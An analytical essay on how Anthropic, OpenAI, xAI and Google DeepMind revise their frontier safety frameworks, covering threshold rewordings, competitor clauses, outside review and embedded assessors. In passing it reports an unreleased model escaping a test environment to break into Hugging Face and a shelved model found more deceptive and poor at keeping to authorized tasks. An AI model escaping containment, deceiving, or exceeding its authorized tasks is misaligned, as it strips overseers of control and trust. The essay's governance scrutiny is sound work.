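A company in this position can avoid what the threshold would require without amending it. Its staff choose which tests count, how hard to try to get the best performance out of a model, and how to read a borderline result. Each choice involves honest uncertainty, and none requires a board vote or an entry in the changelog. A generous reading of a test also draws much less attention than an amendment to the threshold. A rigid threshold can therefore lead a company to rationalize its test results instead of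 a change to the threshold.

Anthropic's own statements show how much room there was for judgment. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than depend on those assessments, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible, but it was possible because the amount of work was manageable, and Anthropic could not have treated the higher threshold so casually.

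According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated version anticipated. The criticism shows that a company can reach a reassuring conclusion on inadequate grounds even while the threshold stays fixed, though it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic rationalized.

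Karnofsky had wanted the old commitment removed, so his testimony is not neutral, but it is still an awkward admission for an employee because it casts doubt on the company's earlier assessments. If he is right, a company could address the problem by making it less burdensome to cross a threshold or by letting someone else assess whether it has crossed one. Version 3.0 relies mainly on the first remedy, with a little of the second.

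### Replies to the defence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and commenters on LessWrong replied that a commitment isn't real if its author can change it at will. On this view, Anthropic can't defend the change by saying the policy always allowed amendments. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so it means little if the company can drop it as that time approaches.

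The timing of the company's benefits strengthens the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A public promise to pause brings such benefits from the day the company makes it, but the company may not have to pause until years later, if ever. If it can withdraw the promise in between, it keeps the benefits without having to pause.

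But the reply does not answer Karnofsky's point about measurement. If Anthropic had made the promise unbreakable, its testers would have faced more pressure, because their results would have been the only way out of it. An unbreakable promise needs a measurement that the company does not control, and none of the earlier versions provided one.

GovAI's position falls between the two sides. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It values the transparency of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but notes that they still depend largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. Its main worry is that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It concludes that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and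 how those companies react.

### One threshold in four wordings

After the rewrite, Anthropic amended the policy four times in less than five months. It changed the threshold for automated AI research twice in that period, after already rewording it in version 3.0. These changes matter because small differences in wording determine what counts as crossing the threshold.

All four wordings involve a doubling in the rate of progress. Because progress compounds, this means fitting two years of growth into one and multiplying their gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a company whose training compute grows 3-fold in a year while its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in effective scale. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would usually achieve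 much less, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the rate of progress.

The versions differ in what they compare the new rate with:

- **Version 2.2** used the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated this at about 35-fold a year, from growth of 4.2 times in compute, 2.8 times in algorithms and 3 times in improvements after training. Doubled, that came to roughly 1,000-fold.
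- **Version 3.0** kept the period but dropped the figures. A model would cross if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
- **Version 3.1** compared the rate with what Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. The doubling also had to be plausibly due to automation, in such a way that the trend could lead to further acceleration.
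- **Version 3.4** requires a doubling against two rates, the one Anthropic would expect without AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now seem likely, where before it only had to be possible.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also count the threshold as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, whatever the rate of progress.

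Suppose a company's models used to improve 9-fold a year, both on average from 2018 to 2024 and in its best years before AI did much of the work. Then chips become scarce and the easy discoveries run out. Without AI, the models would now improve only 3-fold a year. The company still needs its human researchers, but AI speeds up their work enough to keep the improvement at 9-fold. A 9-fold improvement equals two successive 3-fold improvements, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, yet a chart of the company's progress shows the same steady line as before.

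| Version | Annual improvement needed to cross | Does the company cross at 9-fold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 81-fold, twice the average rate of 2018 to 2024 | No |
| 3.0 | 81-fold, if "progress" means overall capabilities | No, but perhaps yes if doubling researchers' productivity is enough |
| 3.1 | 9-fold, twice the rate expected without AI | Yes, provided the trend could lead to further acceleration |
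| 3.4 | 81-fold, since it must double the best earlier rate as well | No |

The answer changed to yes on 2 April 2026 and back to no on 8 July, although nothing about the company had changed. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI. In the invented case, the slowdown from other causes may well keep cancelling out the speed-up from AI, so progress may stay constant.

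This is a real argument about the danger. The new wording also makes the result easier to check, because it uses a past rate of progress. Version 3.1 depended heavily on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. But the new wording gives less warning. If the chip shortage ended, the hypothetical company's progress could jump, and its threshold would not have been crossed while the ability behind the jump was developing.

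The July wording is looser than version 3.1, since any company that meets the new condition on the rate also meets the old one, but not vice versa. Compared with version 2.2, it looks more like a return to the original idea with a different baseline. Perhaps Anthropic accidentally made the condition easier to meet in April while trying to clear up an ambiguity.

The public would have had trouble noticing the April change. On its updates page, Anthropic explained that readers had been unsure whether version 3.0 meant doubling the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that it meant the rate of progress. It didn't mention there that it had also replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of progress without AI. In the changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Readers who knew what to look for could find the rest in the marked-up comparison.

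The July change invites suspicion because it took effect one week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models, but on the company's own estimate, the models would also have stayed below the threshold in version 3.1. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic found in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

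Raising the threshold also raised the point at which outside review becomes compulsory, because a model counts as highly capable only once it crosses that threshold. Anthropic did not mention this consequence in its changelog.

### The other amendments

Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the trustees more power over outside review. They can now ask for a review of any Risk Report, even if the two conditions for a compulsory review are not met. Anthropic must also brief them regularly and get their approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required it to consult them on that choice. This is a clear tightening, but it has no effect unless the trustees use their new powers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not done so by August, and thought they should at least do so the next time.

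Version 3.3, from 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's stated purpose was to track the threat more closely. The change moved the threshold in both directions:

| | Version 3.0 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help, for instance, a moderately resourced team that has experts | Take the place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
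| Harm the weapon could cause | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model that saved a team of experts a great deal of time on an exceptionally deadly weapon could have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one unless it could also replace a missing specialist. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Whether this change tightens or loosens the threshold depends on which kind of model is likelier to come first, so a one-way ratchet would have been hard to apply to it.

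Version 3.4 changed who sees the complete reports. Before July, all employees with regular clearance received them without redactions. Now Anthropic must give the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. That is reasonable, but Anthropic had presented the wide circulation of full reports as a check, because employees could object if the public version hid too much. The policy does not specify who selects the 200, and a fixed minimum covers a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

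The same version requires Anthropic to disclose publicly that it has made redactions, which it was already doing. It also allows a report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and lets several reviewers divide a report among them as long as at least one reviews each part.

Anthropic also changed its requirements for internal criticism. In version 3.0, separate internal reviewers had to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to solicit internal feedback, and the reviewers no longer had to be separate. In the changelog for version 3.1, Anthropic noted an amendment to how it uses this feedback and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

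Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026) still referred to the July version as the latest. Anthropic intends to add a framework on how fast AI development should go, alongside its rules for individual models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### METR's access and what it found

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access to the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Amodei describes embedding evaluators in this way as a voluntary, unilateral step by Anthropic, and he wants legislation to require it of other developers too.

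METR reviewed the August report in parts. In October it covered the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue harmful goals of their own. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then, contrary to Anthropic's finding.

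METR based this on a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers thus learned that an independent group with good access disagreed with the company on a threshold, but they could not follow enough of the argument to judge who was right.

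Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9-fold a year, that interval would correspond to about 17-fold to 729-fold a year, and the threshold is 81-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from its published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though the interval is also consistent with the opposite conclusion.

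Anthropic soon changed its answer. In early November, it wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. One day earlier, in its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

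Karnofsky's theory would have predicted something like this. Once crossing the threshold no longer required Anthropic to stop, the company announced the crossing based on a forecast, before it had found a model that crossed. But the risk of being sued for misleading investors in a prospectus could also explain the honest measurement, as could the presence of an outsider, METR, which had published its findings only five days before. One case is not enough to separate these explanations.

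It is also unclear whether the announcement obliges Anthropic to get an outside review. The policy requires one for reports on a *model* that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has announced that its rate of progress has crossed it and that its newest released model has not. The policy leaves such questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

At the end of the month, the company paused anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the pause will last six weeks and that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Version 3.1 had expressly left Anthropic free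 to pause when the policy did not require it. The pause is evidence against the fear that a company will never stop without a binding promise. But the old policy had tied the end of a pause to a security standard, whereas Amodei referred only to whether the company was satisfied. The company will make that judgment when it has a finished model it could release.

### Whether an outsider can refuse a change

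Under version 3.4, Anthropic's board still decides whether to change the policy, and no outsider can block a change. METR's staff can study the company's models and criticize its reports, but the policy gives them no vote on where thresholds are set, and they can't stop a rewording that would make their findings irrelevant.

Anthropic accepts in principle that outsiders should be able to refuse, at least for the industry as a whole. It writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it has not given anyone such a power over its own thresholds.

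The trustees come closest, because they can reject a proposed reviewer and refuse a Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk. Both rights exist only in the policy, so the board could remove either by an ordinary amendment after hearing the trustees' objections.

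## OpenAI's conditions for lowering its requirements when a rival moves first

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals might not pause with it. OpenAI had addressed the same worry ten months earlier, in April 2025. It kept its requirements but added a competitor clause, which lists the conditions under which OpenAI could lower them in response to a rival's conduct.

The clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. It concerns rival systems that reach either of the framework's two thresholds, High or Critical. (Critical is the upper one, for abilities that open an unprecedented route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) If another developer builds or releases such a system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may lower the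 safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

The clause does not change the threshold. A model that reaches High still counts as High after an adjustment, but OpenAI may release it with weaker safeguards. Campos and colleagues' reasoning implies that a company that does this has either accepted more risk or changed its estimate of the risk. OpenAI relies on the second explanation, on the grounds that its own safeguards prevent less harm once the danger already exists elsewhere.

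OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), summarizes the clause but mentions only systems that a rival releases, whereas the framework also covers systems still in development. The summary also leaves out the promise to share information.

### Who judges each step

OpenAI judges all four steps itself. Under the framework's general rules, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group is a committee of company leaders. Whoever makes the decision also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can act without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

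| Step | What OpenAI decides | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the rival's conduct | How much proof is enough | Part of it, for a released model. Almost nothing for a model still in development |
| Acknowledge the adjustment | When to publish, and in how much detail | That a statement exists. If there is none, OpenAI may have changed nothing or kept quiet |
| Assess the overall risk | What counts as a meaningful increase | Very little, since the clause does not require OpenAI to publish the assessment |
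| Stay more protective | How to compare two sets of safeguards | Only as much as the information OpenAI shares allows |

The first step is difficult. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and some of its safeguards will be secret. A company that relies on public information may therefore overrate the rival's model and underrate its safeguards, and both errors make an adjustment seem more justified.

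OpenAI has since badly misjudged one of its own models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI would have had much less information about a rival's model.

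The third step depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three assumptions behind the claim that a second poorly guarded model adds no risk: bad actors know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both together. The brief rates the first two assumptions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. A terrorist may well try the most famous model before the least guarded one, which matters for a company as well known as OpenAI.

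The claim is weaker still for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever other chatbots do. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%. OpenAI's thresholds cover only severe harms, so the clause applies to the loss-of-control example but not the medical one.

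The fourth step is the clause's main protection, and OpenAI says it is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But the framework has no scale for comparing safeguards. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the sections on safeguards for specifying no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI hasn't set how sure it must be that its own safeguards work, it will be hard to show that they work better than another developer's.

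The clause also has no end date. If the rival later improves its safeguards, nothing requires OpenAI to restore its own.

Rivals' conduct can also count in a second way, without any of these conditions. Before each release, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about those companies' safeguards. The group could find modest safeguards sufficient because a rival's model is already out. OpenAI would then have decided that its model met the requirement without lowering it, so it would not have to announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

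### Earlier and later clauses

The idea goes back to METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, the model for most later frameworks. METR accepted that a company might want to keep scaling if careless rivals did, but the company would then have to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

Under OpenAI's clause, the company says that its adjustment leaves the overall risk about the same, which is much easier than calling its own work unsafe. A company that has to do that will expect questions from its staff and from governments, so it will probably use the exception only when it must.

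Anthropic's first clause, from 2023, was also meant for desperate circumstances. Williams and colleagues quote it alongside the later wordings:

| Clause | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk for the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate |
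| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Take the four steps |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security | Nothing specified |

Between 2023 and 2025, the clauses came to cover more ordinary situations. Rivals with weaker safeguards are normal in a competitive industry, unlike bad actors about to cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI commits to disclosing less than Anthropic did in 2024, since it has to acknowledge only the adjustment and not the danger. However, Anthropic's clause did not require its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, so it could have lowered them to the same level.

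In its February version, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols as a whole might depend on what others did. In the September version, the company removed that sentence and tied only its recommended security levels to rivals' models, though it still says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix on competitors that can release the company from a promise to delay if its rivals are careless, but can also require it to do more if they are careful. Unlike a clause that only permits loosening, this gives a company some reason to hope that its rivals are careful and to help them become so.

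Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Three of them, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, build the comparison into the assessment itself. Meta's framework is the most extreme case, because a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Once two equally capable models are available, one could argue that neither meets this definition. Meta would then have no adjustment to announce, because the threshold would have moved without Meta changing its framework.

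### Where matching the weakest or the strongest rival leads

Suppose a firm's safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and that Firm A scores 90, B scores 80 and C scores 50. Each may lower its score to 2 points above that of its weakest rival, and does so whenever it can because safeguards are expensive.

C is the weakest rival of both A and B, so they both go down to 52. C's weakest rival is now at 52, which would allow C a score of 54, but C is already below that and stays at 50. A and B are still more protective than C, as the rule requires, but the least careful firm has set the level for everyone, and the average has dropped from 73 to 51.

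Now suppose C cuts its safeguards to 30 for a rushed launch, and A and B follow to 32. A few months later C restores its safeguards to 50. The rule doesn't require A and B to go back up, and since C's weakest rival is now at 32, C may go down to 34. One firm's temporary lapse has permanently lowered the common level by nearly 20 points.

Measurement errors do more damage. If the firms start again at 90, 80 and 50, but each underrates its rivals' safeguards by 5 points, A takes C's 50 for 45 and moves to 47. B then takes A's 47 for 42 and moves to 44, and C takes B's 44 for 39 and moves to 41. Each move ends 3 points below the last because the 5-point error exceeds the 2-point margin by 3. After five rounds the firms are at 11, 8 and 5, though each believed at every move that it was staying above its weakest rival.

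Under the opposite rule, each firm must be at least as protective as its *strongest* rival. B and C then rise to 90, and A stays at 90. If C lapses, it has to return to 90, and the others stay where they are. The rule needs the words "at least" because, if a firm could also come down to match its strongest rival, A could move first, to B's 80, and all three would end up at 80.

| Rule | A | B | C |
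|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 points above the weakest rival | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| The same, after C's temporary drop to 30 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| The same from the start, with rivals underrated by 5 points, after five rounds | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| At least equal to the strongest rival | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The upward rule has drawbacks too. If A's 90 points include a safeguard that proves pointless, all three firms end up adopting it, and none can drop it while the other two have it. A fourth firm that ignored the rule would also gain a competitive advantage over all three.

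Real companies would not behave this mechanically. Safeguards can't all be measured on one scale, and a firm may keep strong ones because its customers want them or because it fears being sued. But the example shows which details of OpenAI's clause matter most, since a margin above the weakest rival protects little unless firms measure one another's safeguards accurately and restore their own when the rival does.

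Other industries have used something closer to the upward rule. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### The argument over the clause

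Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, saw OpenAI's revision as a sign that a race to the bottom was speeding up. GovAI's more cautious brief accepts that measuring a model's marginal risk is generally sensible, but objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline. It warns of both a sudden race and the slower "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum had described.

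The brief also suggests that using the clause could hurt OpenAI in court. A company that recognizes a risk, guards against it and later weakens its safeguards because of a competitor would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement that the clause requires would be good evidence against it. This should make OpenAI reluctant to invoke the clause, but it could also make the less public route through baseline risk more attractive.

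Defenders of such clauses reply that a careful company that holds back alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument for its own rewrite.

That may be right, but it supports a different clause from the one OpenAI wrote. OpenAI may drop a safeguard if it no longer reduces the overall risk by much. If a safeguard does reduce the risk but is so expensive that OpenAI is losing its lead, OpenAI would have to keep it under the third step. To drop it, the company would have to argue that its lead is itself a protection and include that in the assessment of overall risk. The framework does not rule this out, and this argument could justify almost any reduction in safeguards, because every safeguard costs something and every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals.

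The law may also limit the clause. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company consider openly available models when deciding how well to secure its own model against theft. It is less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for safeguards against misuse or accidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Its test for accepting a risk refers to the scale and probability of harm and the safeguards in place, but does not mention rivals. OpenAI might therefore satisfy all four steps and still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable in itself.

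### What OpenAI did in 2026

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used or reworded the clause. When its own models caused trouble in 2026, it tightened its safeguards and slowed down.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It slowed work on the model and told the White House that the release would be late. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor far more of its training and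 testing, which took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which counts against the view that no company will hold back alone. But it restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The delay lasted only a few weeks, and a company that accepted it might still refuse to wait a year.

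The episode also tested two passages of the framework unrelated to rivals. One requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls while it worked out the new requirements, and three weeks after its first finding it was training at full scale again. This may well fit the framework's wording, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it while full-scale training was on hold.

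In the other passage, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a rewrite and conceded that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

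This delay matters because the competitor clause applies to safeguards that the framework requires. If the new monitoring is only a company practice, OpenAI could respond to a rival that lacks such monitoring by dropping its own, without having to take any of the four steps. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) similarly says the real test will be whether the next framework makes the emergency safeguards permanent requirements.

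On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

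This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will keep to a standard even when that means giving up a product. But OpenAI set the standard itself and decided what counted as falling short. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider would need the pass mark and both models' results to tell whether the successor was better or the standard had become easier.

OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company said that stricter demands for evidence slow its releases and that outside parties test its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Its 2025 framework had promised outside tests of a model's abilities only if OpenAI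 thought them warranted, and only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, along with government measures that change their incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. If the developers agreed on common safeguards and someone enforced them, OpenAI would have less reason to keep a clause for lowering its own requirements when a rival lacks safeguards.

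### What the embedded assessors may publish

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside groups that will work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

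The assessors could make the fourth step of the competitor clause easier to check, since they can find out how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But confirming that these safeguards are more protective than a rival's requires knowing the rival's equally well. METR's staff, unusually, also have access to Anthropic, so METR could in principle compare the two companies, though it would have to avoid revealing what either considers confidential.

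## Unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, and laws that require reasons

Anthropic publishes a reason, though sometimes an incomplete one, for most changes to its framework. Other companies have explained less. In 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Google DeepMind rewrote parts of their frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compared the old and new versions and found that several commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Since then, California has begun to require large developers to justify such changes publicly, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's code of practice places a similar duty on companies that sign it.

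SaferAI made the comparison as part of a larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The study gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Its criteria come from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, and Campos also worked on the study. It therefore measures companies against SaferAI's own idea of good practice, which borrows heavily from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

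The criteria give equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by copying provisions from others.

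The study rates only companies' published commitments. A company with strong but unpublished practices gets a low score, and a company can get a high one by committing to thresholds that are far too lax. Firm wording such as "we will" also scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The study is therefore better at detecting weaker commitments than weaker conduct. Meta, for example, scores a point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

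None of the twelve companies reached 25% for defining how much risk it will accept in terms that an outsider could verify. This makes it hard to apply Campos and colleagues' method of questioning a revision, which compares the changed threshold with the safeguards and the risk tolerance. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the others scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had promised a workstream for finding new categories of risk. A company that doesn't look for new dangers can learn too late that its thresholds cover the wrong ones, even if it holds every review on schedule.

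### What the two companies rewrote

xAI and Google DeepMind were the only companies to update their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its analysis. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a new version in August. Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 in September.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, commitments in general | "would" | "may" |
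| xAI, outside testing | External red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test the safeguards | xAI "may" give external red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
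| Google DeepMind, weapons | Refers to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
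| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Version 3.0 also introduced the comparison with rivals' models.

The small change from "would" to "may" is important because a company that promises to notify the police immediately breaks its promise if it doesn't, while a company that says it may notify them can choose not to without breaking its word.

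Some of the other changes are easier to defend. A list of laboratory protocols can go out of date, and testing how much a model helps in a realistic scenario may well be a better way to judge danger. But whether a model crosses the threshold then depends on the scenario. If the company can choose an easier or harder scenario for each model, the wording of the threshold hardly limits the company.

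The new wording on AI research removes the number and the fixed period. The number was only an example, and nobody can measure the pace of research precisely, so Google DeepMind may have thought that "2x" suggested more accuracy than it had. Removing the period is harder to justify. In a hypothetical laboratory, model efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year from 2020 to 2024, twice in 2025 and three times in 2026.

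| Baseline for judging the pace of 2026 | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Average of 2020 to 2024 | 2 times |
| Average of 2020 to 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 2025 only | 1.5 times |

The laboratory has reached the example figure under the old wording, but the new wording lets it choose any of these baselines and then decide whether the result is "substantial". If it keeps the same pace in 2027 and uses 2026 as its baseline, it will find no acceleration, although it is still moving twice as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. Anthropic also changed the baseline of its own threshold for AI research several times, but outsiders could use its log and marked-up texts to do this kind of arithmetic with the actual definitions.

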